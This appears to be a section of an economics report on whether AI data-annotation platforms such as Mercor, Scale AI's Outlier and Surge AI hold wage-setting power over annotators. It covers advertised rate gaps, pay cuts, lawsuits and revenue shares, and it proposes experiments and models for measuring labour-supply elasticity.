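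An employer may make unequal offers because one doctor's work is worth more than another's, rather than because it is exploiting such differences. Roussille and Scuderi (2026), in *Bidding for Talent*, tested competing explanations on Hired.com, a recruitment site mainly for software engineers. Candidates state the salary they want, and firms include a proposed salary, or bid, when inviting them to interview. Firms bid the same amount for every candidate on only 2.6% of jobs, and 77% of bids exactly matched the candidate's stated salary.

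They compared perfect competition with four models of firms that have power over pay. In two of the four, firms take account of how their own bid changes the competition for a candidate. In one of these two, and in one of the others, firms also use a candidate's profile to predict how much that person values the firm's other attractions, and bid less if the answer is "a lot". The test has four steps:

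1. Estimate how candidates value each firm apart from pay. The best evidence comes from people who accepted one firm's bid and rejected another's at the same salary.
2. For each model of conduct, calculate the markdown that a firm would choose. Adding it back to the bid gives the value that the firm must have placed on the candidate.
3. Find something that changes the competition for candidates without changing how productive they are. Profiles stayed visible for two weeks by default, so the number of candidates per firm rose and fell quickly.
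4. Check whether the calculated values move with that number. Under the right model, they should not.

Suppose a firm bids $140,000 for two equally good engineers, one in a fortnight with many rival firms and one in a fortnight with few. A model with a 20% markdown in both fortnights implies that each engineer is worth $175,000 to the firm. A model in which the markdown rises to 30% when rivals are few implies that the first engineer is worth $175,000 and the second $200,000. Since the engineers are equally good, the second model must be wrong.

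The simplest of the four models did best. In it, firms have power over pay, but they neither behave strategically towards rivals nor adjust bids to candidates' predicted preferences. Candidates received fewer bids when there were more of them per firm, but the bids were no lower relative to the salaries they had asked for. The preferred model gives an average markdown of 19.5%, compared with 26.6% for the version with strategic behaviour. It also did best when Roussille and Scuderi used different instruments and when they used final salary offers.

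Roussille and Scuderi found that markdowns were nearly uniform, although pay varied a great deal between candidates. This may not hold in a small speciality. More than 2,000 firms bid for candidates in San Francisco, the area they analysed, so most firms had little reason to think about any particular rival. A platform with two competitors has much more reason to do so. The test can also rank only the models that researchers include, and Roussille and Scuderi did not test for collusion.

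A similar test for annotators would need data on every offer a person had at the time, including those she turned down and those from other platforms. Records of completed work show only the offer she accepted. Researchers would also need the project features that matter to annotators, such as length and subject, and the information the platform had about the annotator when it set the rate. If annotators name a rate when they sign up, the data should include it, since the platform may match it.

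It would be harder to find an event that changes the competition for annotators but not the value of their work. The end of a rival platform's project leaves more specialists looking for tasks, but their work may also have lost value. If the project ended because AI developers no longer needed Polish medical data, the same annotations would be worth less to every other buyer.

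## What do current pay and contracts show?

Annotation platforms advertise very different rates for what looks like the same work. For work open to US residents on December 4, 2026, the highest-paying platform in a typical category advertised 4.35 times the rate of the lowest-paying one, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The gap was widest in a category combining law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24.

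In a perfectly competitive market, a platform that paid a quarter of its rival's rate for identical work would have no annotators. Gaps like these could be a sign of wage-setting power, but only if the work is similar and the lower-paid annotators could have got the better-paid jobs.

### What could explain the gaps

AITraining.jobs is a job board, so it benefits when annotators visit to compare platforms. It collects rates from the platforms' public listings, which may differ from what the platforms actually pay. On that day it found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the gaps in four fields across all hiring locations.

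| Field | Platforms compared | Highest median | Lowest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | 15 | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 5 |
| Law | 11 | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7 |
| Finance and accounting | 17 | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | 18 | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 4 |

Location explains part of the widest gaps. When AITraining.jobs counts roles in all countries, the ratio for law, medicine and finance rises from 12.5 to 25, partly because Surge AI and the lowest-paying platform, Welo Data, hire in different places. But the typical ratio is slightly lower across all roles (3.8) than across those open to US residents, so location is probably not the main cause of the typical gap. It may still contribute, since a role open to Americans may also be open to people in countries where $24 an hour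 is good pay.

Skill and task probably matter more. A finance project may involve checking figures on invoices or judging a model's valuation of a company. Red-teaming and safety is a narrower category, which includes trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but median pay for roles open to US residents still ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. Those two platforms may also want people with different experience.

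The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest also grows with the number of platforms compared. If rates varied at random across platforms, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs, the highest would typically be about 1.8 times the lowest among two platforms and about 5.7 times the lowest among 15.

Search frictions would be the explanation most relevant to monopsony. If an annotator earns $25 an hour and another platform pays $109 for the same task, she would earn $3,360 more there on a 40-hour project. Even with a one in 20 chance of being accepted, she could justify spending almost seven hours on the application. A fourfold gap for the same work could therefore last only if few annotators knew about the better job or the better-paying platform rejected most applicants.

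Search costs can sustain a pay gap of 20% or 30% more easily than a fourfold one, because a few hours of unpaid tests may cancel out the smaller gain. Most of the fourfold gap probably reflects differences in the work and the workers, and the rate card does not show how much of it would remain between identical jobs.

### From $15 to $400 an hour

The highest rates go to people with scarce professional skills. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

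Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits such specialists, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is an average of about $133 each per day, but hourly pay cannot be calculated without knowing how long they work. A contractor would earn $133 in less than three hours at $50 an hour, or in more than eight hours at $16.

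In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), puts the company's network at more than five million experts, over 160 times the number of contractors in The Star's figure. Most of the network is therefore idle on any given day. Some of these people may want work and find none, which would be evidence of rationing, but others may have signed up once and lost interest.

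The best recent survey of American annotators found much lower pay. It appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. The report combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year.

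About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay for time without tasks. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn $11.76 per hour, counting the waiting time.

Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points for many of these shares. Workers in contact with a union may also be less happy with their pay than other workers. The survey is good evidence that some Americans do this work for about $15 an hour, but weaker evidence that $15 is typical.

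Advertised pay can also exceed what annotators earn. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a British worker who joined Scale AI's platform Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged at most $11.25 an hour. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people who had worked for Outlier or its competitors. One in the United States estimated earning less than $5 an hour after counting unpaid time, and one in Germany estimated $7.

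#### Why the level of pay does not settle the question

An attorney who earns $400 an hour has a markdown of 43% if her work is worth $700 an hour to the platform after its other costs. An annotator who earns $15 has a markdown of only 6% if his work is worth $16. The platform may have to pay the attorney a high rate to draw her away from her other clients.

A scarce skill does not guarantee that a worker has good alternatives. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a specialist workforce that includes underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and professionals facing layoffs. Some may accept a rate well below what they earned before. Other specialists have full-time jobs and annotate in the evenings, so they can stop without losing their main income.

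It is equally unclear how financial need affects lower-paid workers' response to a pay cut. In the American survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. People in that position may accept a pay cut because they cannot risk a week without income, or they may look harder for a platform that pays a dollar more. The survey did not measure which response is more common.

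### When a platform cuts its rate

The clearest recent case of a lower rate for similar work involves Mercor and Meta. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor told contractors that a project called Musen was ending because of "project scope changes". Mercor then offered them places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of 24%.

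Forbes spoke with five Musen contractors, who had reviewed video and audio from Facebook and Instagram. Several people affected by the change said the new offer came within hours. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that about 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, citing Business Insider, reports that a Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" without saying which details were wrong.

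The offer suggests that Mercor expected to find enough people at the lower rate, but none of these reports gives the number who accepted. If 5,000 annotators had been working on Musen when it ended, and the two jobs had differed only in pay, about 4,900 would have accepted at an η of 0.1, 2,900 at an η of 2, and 1,700 at an η of 4.

The jobs may also have differed in ways that mattered to annotators. Futurism reports that Mercor justified the lower rate in an email by promising "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours. If an annotator spent 30% of her time on Musen waiting for tasks without pay, her $21 hourly rate was effectively $14.70. If she waited only 10% of the time on Nova, her $16 rate would be effectively $14.40, almost the same. But if she waited as much as before, her effective wage would fall by the full 24%.

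Mercor's pay cut would have widened its markdown if Meta was still paying it the same price for each hour of work. If Meta had reduced that price, the MRP of the work to Mercor would have fallen, and even an employer without monopsony power would have paid less. Rates were also falling elsewhere in the industry, according to Briefly, so annotators may have had fewer good alternatives than if only Mercor had cut pay.

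Business Insider interviewed five current and former Outlier contractors and obtained internal messages. According to Briefly's summary of that reporting, *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, the contractors complained about pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and dwindling work, and workers were "increasingly leaving the platform altogether". These departures are consistent with any η well above zero. But pay and the amount of work fell together, so the departures don't show how many people left because of pay.

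#### A raise, followed by the end of the contract

At Appen, by contrast, American workers training a Google model won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and union organising, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO. Appen evidently had some room to pay more, at least for a time. A year later, Google announced that it was ending the contract.

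Google said it was seeking efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. It could be expected to end the contract if $14.50 was more than the work was worth to it, but it probably had other reasons to change supplier too. The case shows that annotators who win a raise from a platform risk losing the work when the client can take it elsewhere.

### What clients pay and what annotators receive

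Most platforms do not publish both their prices and their payments to annotators. The best available figures are for Mercor. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

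For every $100 that clients pay, annotators therefore receive about $67. This is consistent with Mercor's claim about daily pay. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

The remaining $33 would be the markdown only if Mercor had no other costs and could sell more work at the same price. In that case, the simple rule would give an η of about 2. But Mercor also has to recruit annotators, manage projects and check the work. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run AI models, as on employees' salaries.

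Costs that rise with each hour of annotation reduce the MRP. If these costs are $10 of every $100, the MRP is $90, the markdown is 26% and η is about 2.9. If they are $20, the markdown is 16% and η is about 5. Fixed costs such as office rent do not change the MRP, although Mercor must still pay them.

The gap is also weak evidence of who has power over whom. In the four hypothetical cases below, the client pays $30 for an hour of work and the annotator receives $20.

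| What explains the gap | Value to client | Platform's other costs | Platform's profit | Platform's markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs alone | $30 | $10 | $0 | 0% |
| Platform's power over annotators | $30 | $2 | $8 | 29% |
| Costs, with a client that has power over the platform | $60 | $10 | $0 | 0% |
| Power at both stages | $60 | $2 | $8 | 29% |

When the client has power over the platform, annotators' pay can be far below the value of their work even if the platform makes no profit. A client that negotiates a lower price can narrow the gap between that price and annotators' pay, so a small gap does not prove that annotators receive most of what their work is worth.

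The $8 profit could also come from the platform's power over clients. If the platform had to lower its price on all projects to sell one more hour, that hour would add less than $30 to its revenue. The annotator might then already receive the full marginal revenue product (MRP).

#### Will the gap grow?

茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work) rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At first sight, Mercor seems to expect to pay annotators a much smaller share of the value they create.

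But Mercor is also changing what it sells. In 2026 it bought Deeptune, a maker of simulated software in which AI agents practise office tasks. If Mercor kept selling $100 of annotation and paying $67 for it, and added $50 of software that needs no annotators, its gross margin would rise from 33% to about 55% with no change in pay or the markdown. A rising margin would be better evidence of growing wage-setting power if Mercor reported it separately for annotation.

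### Many platforms, fewer large clients

Annotators appear to have many potential employers. Silva found at least 30 companies supplying data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and cites a business database that lists almost 500 firms in data collection and labelling. AITraining.jobs found 11 platforms advertising rates for legal work alone. This fits poorly with the World Bank's statement that a few large companies provide most of the jobs.

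But these counts do not show each platform's market share, which partly determines its power over pay. Most of the 500 firms may be tiny, and two platforms could employ most of the annotators in a speciality.

Clients look more concentrated. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Silva cites cases in which one client accounted for 14% to 48% of a data firm's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract.

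These clients can withdraw their work quickly. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google, which had reportedly provided $150 million, about a fifth of Scale's revenue, decided to leave. Other clients followed, and a month later Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

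Large clients have strong bargaining power because a platform may depend on one of them while the client buys from many platforms. Telus, another data firm, has warned that losing major contracts could lead clients to push for lower prices. Such pressure would give platforms a reason to cut annotators' rates. But these departures followed a change of ownership and a security problem, so they are not evidence that the clients were trying to reduce pay. Scale told SOMO that Meta's investment had no connection to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

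### Contracts that make it harder to move

Outlier requires its annotators to sign non-disclosure agreements, which AlgorithmWatch describes as standard at similar companies. Projects have code names, and most annotators do not know who the client is. These agreements can make it harder to move to a rival platform, although they do not prevent it. Annotators who cannot discuss their projects have more trouble comparing pay and may be unable to show another platform what they have done. They also cannot easily tell whether they would be working for the same client on a new platform.

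Outlier's terms do not promise work, and annotators have to do only the tasks they accept. Annotators can therefore divide their time between platforms, which a clause banning work for competitors would prevent. The platform can also stop offering tasks without dismissing anyone.

Some terms limit workers' ability to challenge a platform rather than to leave it. Silva cites 2024 reporting that a platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. Such a waiver does not directly change η, but it may make underpaying the workers who stay less risky for a platform.

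### Lawsuits over pay

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco. The complaint alleged that the company had recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to cut their pay (New England Biz Law Update, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). It also accused Scale of docking pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated and of moving workers to lower-paid projects without notice (King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*).

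Scale denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which received preliminary court approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. The law firm King & Siegel represents workers in such cases, so it has an interest in presenting the settlement as a warning to other platforms.

The central legal dispute is whether annotators are employees or independent contractors. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, which would limit how far a platform could use any power over pay. But classification does not show whether a platform has that power, because a platform in a competitive market could misclassify its workers and one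 with a large markdown could classify them correctly.

The allegations about docked pay are more directly relevant to measurement. If a platform advertises $25 an hour but reductions bring average pay down to $20, a researcher who uses the advertised rate will overstate what annotators receive and understate the markdown. Workers also cannot respond to a reduction until they notice it, so the platform may lose fewer people at first than if it had openly cut the rate to $20.

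Other cases remain unresolved or ended without a ruling on pay. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company. Dropping the investigation does not establish that the company paid correctly.

Mercor faces a similar claim on a larger scale. A proposed class action filed in Texas on May 8, 2026 accuses it of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The next month, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is usually private, so if Mercor succeeds, the public is less likely to see records of what it charged clients and paid annotators.

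## How could the elasticity be measured on annotation platforms now?

No economist appears to have published a labour-supply elasticity for a platform that sets annotators' rates itself, such as Outlier, Mercor or Surge AI. The nearest estimate outside Mechanical Turk comes from Microworkers.com, where employers set the pay for small jobs. In *Unemployment and Online Labor*, Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues (2018) used the platform's internal records on American workers from 2011 to 2015 and found an elasticity of about 0.15.

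The jobs included transcribing audio and matching pictures, but also signing up for newsletters and commenting on blogs. Laitenberger and colleagues sorted them into three levels of complexity. They then related average hourly pay at each level to the time workers in different parts of the country spent on tasks at that level. The result therefore describes a change in pay for a whole class of tasks, not a change by one requester.

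The evidence is limited despite the 16,416 observations, because they include at most 60 different pay rates. Pay at each of the three levels was the same across the country in each of the 20 quarters, and nobody randomised it. When Laitenberger and colleagues let the response vary with local unemployment and used an instrument for unemployment, the average elasticity was negative. They have stronger evidence on why people joined. A rise of one percentage point in local unemployment increased registrations by about 11%, so the alternative for many of these workers was probably a local job rather than another platform.

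Estimates for Prolific are higher. Adamo and Cantarella found that hours in an ordinary week had an elasticity of 0.81 to 0.97 with respect to expected pay and 0.29 to 0.40 with respect to unexpected changes in pay. But they measured how long existing workers spent on the site in one week, so their estimates leave out people who would join or quit if pay changed.

### A randomised pay experiment

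A platform could measure its own η by offering different rates for the same project:

1. Recruit two samples, one of annotators who already work on the platform and one of new applicants. The first gives the response of retention to pay and the second the response of recruitment.
2. Randomly offer each person the usual rate, 20% more or 20% less for a new project. Nobody's pay on an existing project changes.
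3. Guarantee the work, for example 15 hours a week for eight weeks. Anyone who wants the hours can then have them, which removes the bias from rationing.
4. Keep the tests, quality thresholds, deadlines and recruitment messages the same for everyone, and hide the rates from the people who review the work.
5. Record who accepts, how many hours they work each week, when they leave and how much they work on rival platforms.

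The lower rate matters because people may respond differently to cuts and raises. *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes* (Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler, 2023) randomised both on Mechanical Turk and found that cuts had larger effects. In the Prolific experiment, pay below what people expected had about twice the effect of pay above it. But Adamo and Cantarella found no such difference in ordinary weeks, when the rate was not constantly on the screen. An experiment that offers only raises could therefore understate how much labour a platform would lose by openly cutting pay.

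The right measurement period depends on how far ahead the platform plans. Eight weeks would suit a platform setting the rate for one project, but would miss people who take a year to hear about better work and qualify for it.

If the platform also had data on annotators' hours on rival platforms, it could split η into the part that comes from annotators working more hours in total and the part that comes from them moving hours from rivals, as Caldwell and Oehlsen did for Uber. It could then predict what would happen if rivals matched a raise.

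Annotators may also compare rates. The honeypot experiments on Mechanical Turk hid each price from the other groups, but people who spend two months on a project are likely to talk to each other. Those with the low rate might leave because it seems unfair, which would make the estimate of η too high. The platform could give everyone in a team the same rate, but it would then need a larger sample.

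### How many people it would take

Suppose half of the annotators accept the usual rate and the platform offers another group 20% more. In logs, a 20% raise is about 0.18, so the expected change in the share who accept is

Δ = 0.5 × η × 0.18

With p for the share who accept, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p)/Δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

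| True η | Raise | Change in acceptance | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 18 points | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 9 points | 480 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.5 points | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.9 points | 48,000 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.5 points | 3,300 |

If annotators respond to pay as weakly as Mechanical Turk workers did, a 20% raise is a poor test because its effect would be hard to detect. An experiment that doubles pay needs far fewer participants, although the elasticity over such a wide range may differ from the elasticity near the current rate.

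Measuring η precisely also takes more people than detecting an effect. If η were estimated at exactly 1 with 480 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7, which corresponds to markdowns from 77% to 37%. Narrowing the interval to between 0.8 and 1.2 would take about 5,800 people in each group. Mercor's Musen project had about 5,000 people at its peak, and splitting them into two equal groups would have measured η to within about 0.3.

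Measuring the effect of pay on hours takes a larger sample than measuring its effect on acceptances, because hours vary more. In Adamo and Cantarella's sample, people worked about nine hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. With that much variation, detecting an η of 1 from a 20% raise would take roughly 1,000 people in each group, or fewer if researchers also knew each person's earlier hours. Assigning rates by team raises the number further, almost doubling it if teams have 20 members and 5% of the variation is between teams.

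### Studies without the platform's help

Outside researchers would first need to know what annotators earn and on which platforms. An and colleagues studied Seattle's delivery rule using trip-level records from the company Gridwise that covered several apps, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*. Annotators could form a similar panel by uploading weekly payment records from every platform they use.

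Workers seem willing to look up such records. Of Adamo and Cantarella's 1,632 participants, 1,377 completed the whole study and reported the earnings that Prolific had logged. On average they remembered earning £23.26 in the week, but the log showed £22.01. The main threat to a panel is self-selection. People who remembered their earnings accurately responded more to pay, and people who keep good records are probably more likely to volunteer, so the panel could overstate η.

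The best event to study with a panel would be a pay floor that applies to only one platform, perhaps because of a legal settlement or a condition in a client's contract. Researchers could compare annotators whose rate rises with those who already earn more than the floor. The main threat is that the platform may respond by admitting fewer people or giving them fewer tasks, so hours would fall even if everyone wanted to work more. A law that covers all platforms would not reveal the elasticity facing one of them, which is why Caldwell and colleagues left three studies of statutory minimum wages out of their review.

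Sudden rate cuts are probably more common. When Mercor offered people on Musen the lower-paid Nova project, a panel could have shown how many accepted and where the others went. The main problem is that the work may change along with the rate, as it would have if Nova offered steadier tasks. Even if only the rate changes, a cut might be a poor guide to the effect of a raise, because annotators may react more strongly to losses.

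A choice survey could show annotators two hypothetical projects, with pay, guaranteed hours, unpaid training and subject varied at random, and let them choose either or neither. If a 10% pay cut at one platform would make 15% of its annotators leave within a week and 40% within a year, the elasticity η is 1.5 in the short run and 4 in the long run. The main threat is that annotators may not do what they say, so researchers should later offer some of them a real project and compare their decisions with their survey answers.

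Adamo and Cantarella asked people a simpler question, which was how high a temporary fee, as a percentage of earnings, they would tolerate before deciding not to work that week. To measure the elasticity facing one platform with this question, researchers would have to tell respondents that only that platform charges the fee.

Exchange rates are the least direct source. Their movements, which Stanton and Thomas used as an instrument for freelancers' bids, also change the local value of a rate posted in dollars. As in Horton's study of the ruble, the main problem is that when the local currency falls, every platform that pays in dollars becomes more attractive at once, often while the local economy is doing badly. Comparing a dollar-paying platform with one that pays in local currency would help with both problems, but it would miss any workers who move to the first platform from rivals that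 also pay in dollars.

### A model of the choice between platforms

With data from several platforms, researchers could estimate all three levels of elasticity together. They could use the nested logit that economists apply to ordinary employers, treating each platform as a group, its projects as the jobs within that group, and doing no annotation work as the remaining option. As before, β measures how much people care about pay, and σ measures how readily they switch within a group.

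The shares are now shares of annotators' potential hours. The formula for one employer's elasticity applies to a single project, with the project's share of the platform's hours in place of the employer's share of its group. If s(g) is the share of potential hours that goes to platform g, and s(0) the share that goes to anything other than annotation, the other two elasticities are

one platform: β × (1 − s(g))

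all platforms: β × s(0)

Suppose β is 2 and σ is 0.6. Suppose also that a platform has 10% of potential hours, one of its projects has a fifth of those hours, and 75% of potential hours go to other activities. The elasticity is then about 4.4 for the project, 1.8 for the platform and 1.5 for all platforms together.

The last two figures are close partly because the model assumes that people who leave a platform divide among the other options in proportion to each option's size. In this example, that implies that 83% of the lost hours would leave annotation altogether, even if annotators regard another platform as the obvious alternative. Researchers can relax the assumption by putting all the platforms in a larger group of their own. If people switch between platforms fairly readily, with a value of 0.5 for the equivalent of σ, the platform's elasticity rises from 1.8 to 3.0 and its markdown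 falls from 36% to 25%. The elasticity for all platforms stays at 1.5.

The estimates also depend on how potential hours are defined. Laitenberger and colleagues counted every hour of the day for everyone in the labour force. With platforms as the only groups, that choice would make s(0) almost 1, and the platform and market-level elasticities would be nearly equal regardless of how annotators behaved. A better starting point would be the hours that qualified people say they could spend on annotation.

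| Data needed for each week | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Rates, bonuses and deductions on each project | To measure actual pay |
| Hours on each project and platform | To calculate the shares |
| The projects each annotator could join | To avoid treating a lack of access as a refusal |
| Times when tasks ran out | To separate a shortage of work from a lack of interest |
| Subject, length and unpaid training | To compare similar projects |
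| Potential hours and other work | To define the option of no annotation |
| Exchange rates and pay changes that apply to the whole company | To provide instruments for pay |
| The number of other projects on the platform | To provide an instrument for the within-platform share |

The biggest difficulty is likely to be determining which platforms each annotator can work on. Caldwell and colleagues recommend models in which workers choose only among the jobs they know about or have been offered. An annotator who has never passed a platform's test cannot respond to its pay. A model that counts her as having turned the platform down will tend to underestimate how strongly annotators respond to pay.

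### What the estimate could predict about a pay floor

In a perfectly competitive market, a minimum rate above the going rate reduces the amount of work. Under monopsony, a minimum rate can raise both pay and employment, which is why *How has labour market power evolved?* (2021) describes one as a traditional remedy. An estimate of η helps predict which effect a given minimum rate will have.

Suppose a platform pays 100 people $20 an hour, with an η of 2 and an MRP of $30, and its MRP falls by 0.5% for each 1% increase in its workforce. The last column of the table shows the case where the workers and the demand for their labour are the same, but many platforms compete to hire them.

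| Minimum hourly rate | People who want the work | Hired by the platform | Hired under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 at $20 | 100 at $20 | 150 at $24.50 |
| $22 | 121 | 121 | 150 at $24.50 |
| $25 | 156 | 144 | 144 |
| $30 | 225 | 100 | 100 |
| $35 | 306 | 73 | 73 |

Any floor between $20 and $30 raises both pay and employment at the platform. If its η were 10, the same $20 wage would imply an MRP of only $22, and a $25 floor would cut the number of people hired from 100 to 77. A regulator who relied on the wrong elasticity could therefore set a floor that puts annotators out of work.

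These predictions assume that the platform can sell the extra work. If its clients have ordered enough for only 100 people, a $25 floor raises those workers' pay but leaves another 56 people waiting for work. The wait may also cancel out the raise, as An and colleagues found among Seattle's delivery drivers, who travelled further between tasks and received less in tips as well.

A platform can prevent the queue by shutting people out. Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*, simulated two ride-hailing platforms in Amsterdam with 200 potential drivers, who could earn €12 an hour elsewhere. With a guaranteed €14.40 an hour, drivers' average income rose from about €12.50 to €14.20. When the platforms could lock drivers out on some days, fewer people had work, but those who did earned even more. The simulation shows how this could happen, but not how large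 the effect is likely to be. An annotation platform could lock workers out by not offering them tasks. It could also pass the cost on to clients, as Uber does to passengers in Fisher's simulations, but it would risk losing their orders.

### The Lyft earnings guarantee as a template

In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in its larger markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges. It extended the guarantee nationwide three months later. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) studied the change in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, using about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. They estimated that drivers' weekly hours rose by 8.6% to 33.3%.

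A driver from a neighbouring market received the guarantee after completing a trip that ended in Los Angeles, so some drivers had it weeks before others. This staggered start allowed several comparisons.

| Comparison | Drivers | Rise in weekly hours | Rise in hourly earnings | Hours response divided by earnings response (in logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers with and without the guarantee, in and near Los Angeles | 55,219 | 33% | 75% | 0.51 |
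| Drivers just inside and just outside the boundary | 9,040 | 19% | 35% | 0.59 |
| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | 22% | 67% | 0.38 |
| The same drivers a year earlier, Los Angeles only, with one start date | 1,335 | 9% | 18% | 0.49 |

The last column looks like an estimate of η, but its closeness to Caldwell and Oehlsen's figure of 0.47 for Uber drivers without access to Lyft is probably a coincidence. Li and colleagues counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, so a driver who waited less between trips would appear to work longer. They also included weeks in which a driver did not work, apparently with hourly earnings of zero. Someone who drove in more weeks would then seem to earn more per hour even if pay had not changed.

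Another problem is that drivers received the guarantee by completing a trip, so everyone in the treated group was active in the week it began. Li and colleagues used weighting and the boundary comparison to make the groups more alike, but the lowest estimate, which has a single start date, is probably the safest.

Along with the guarantee, Lyft began to show drivers what the passenger had paid for each ride and how much the company kept. Hours rose by about 42% among drivers who had sometimes received less than 70% before, but also by about 31% among those who had always received more. Much of the measured response therefore cannot be due to the floor raising pay. Passengers also opened the app about 3% more often. Li and colleagues have not yet established how many of the extra hours came from rival apps.

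An annotation platform could copy the rollout and avoid most of these problems by introducing a minimum rate in randomly chosen countries or projects, showing everyone the same pay information from the start, and recording the hours people offer as well as the hours they work. The minimum would have to raise pay noticeably. Mercor reportedly pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, so guaranteeing them 70% would raise average pay by only about 5%. Detecting an η of 1 from such a small raise would take more than 6,000 people in each group.

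Rationing would still limit what the platform could learn from completed work. More drivers shorten passengers' waits, which can create extra rides and keep the new drivers busy, but a developer that has ordered 50,000 ratings does not usually order more because extra annotators are available. If orders stayed the same, the platform could measure how supply had responded only from the offers of work that people accepted.
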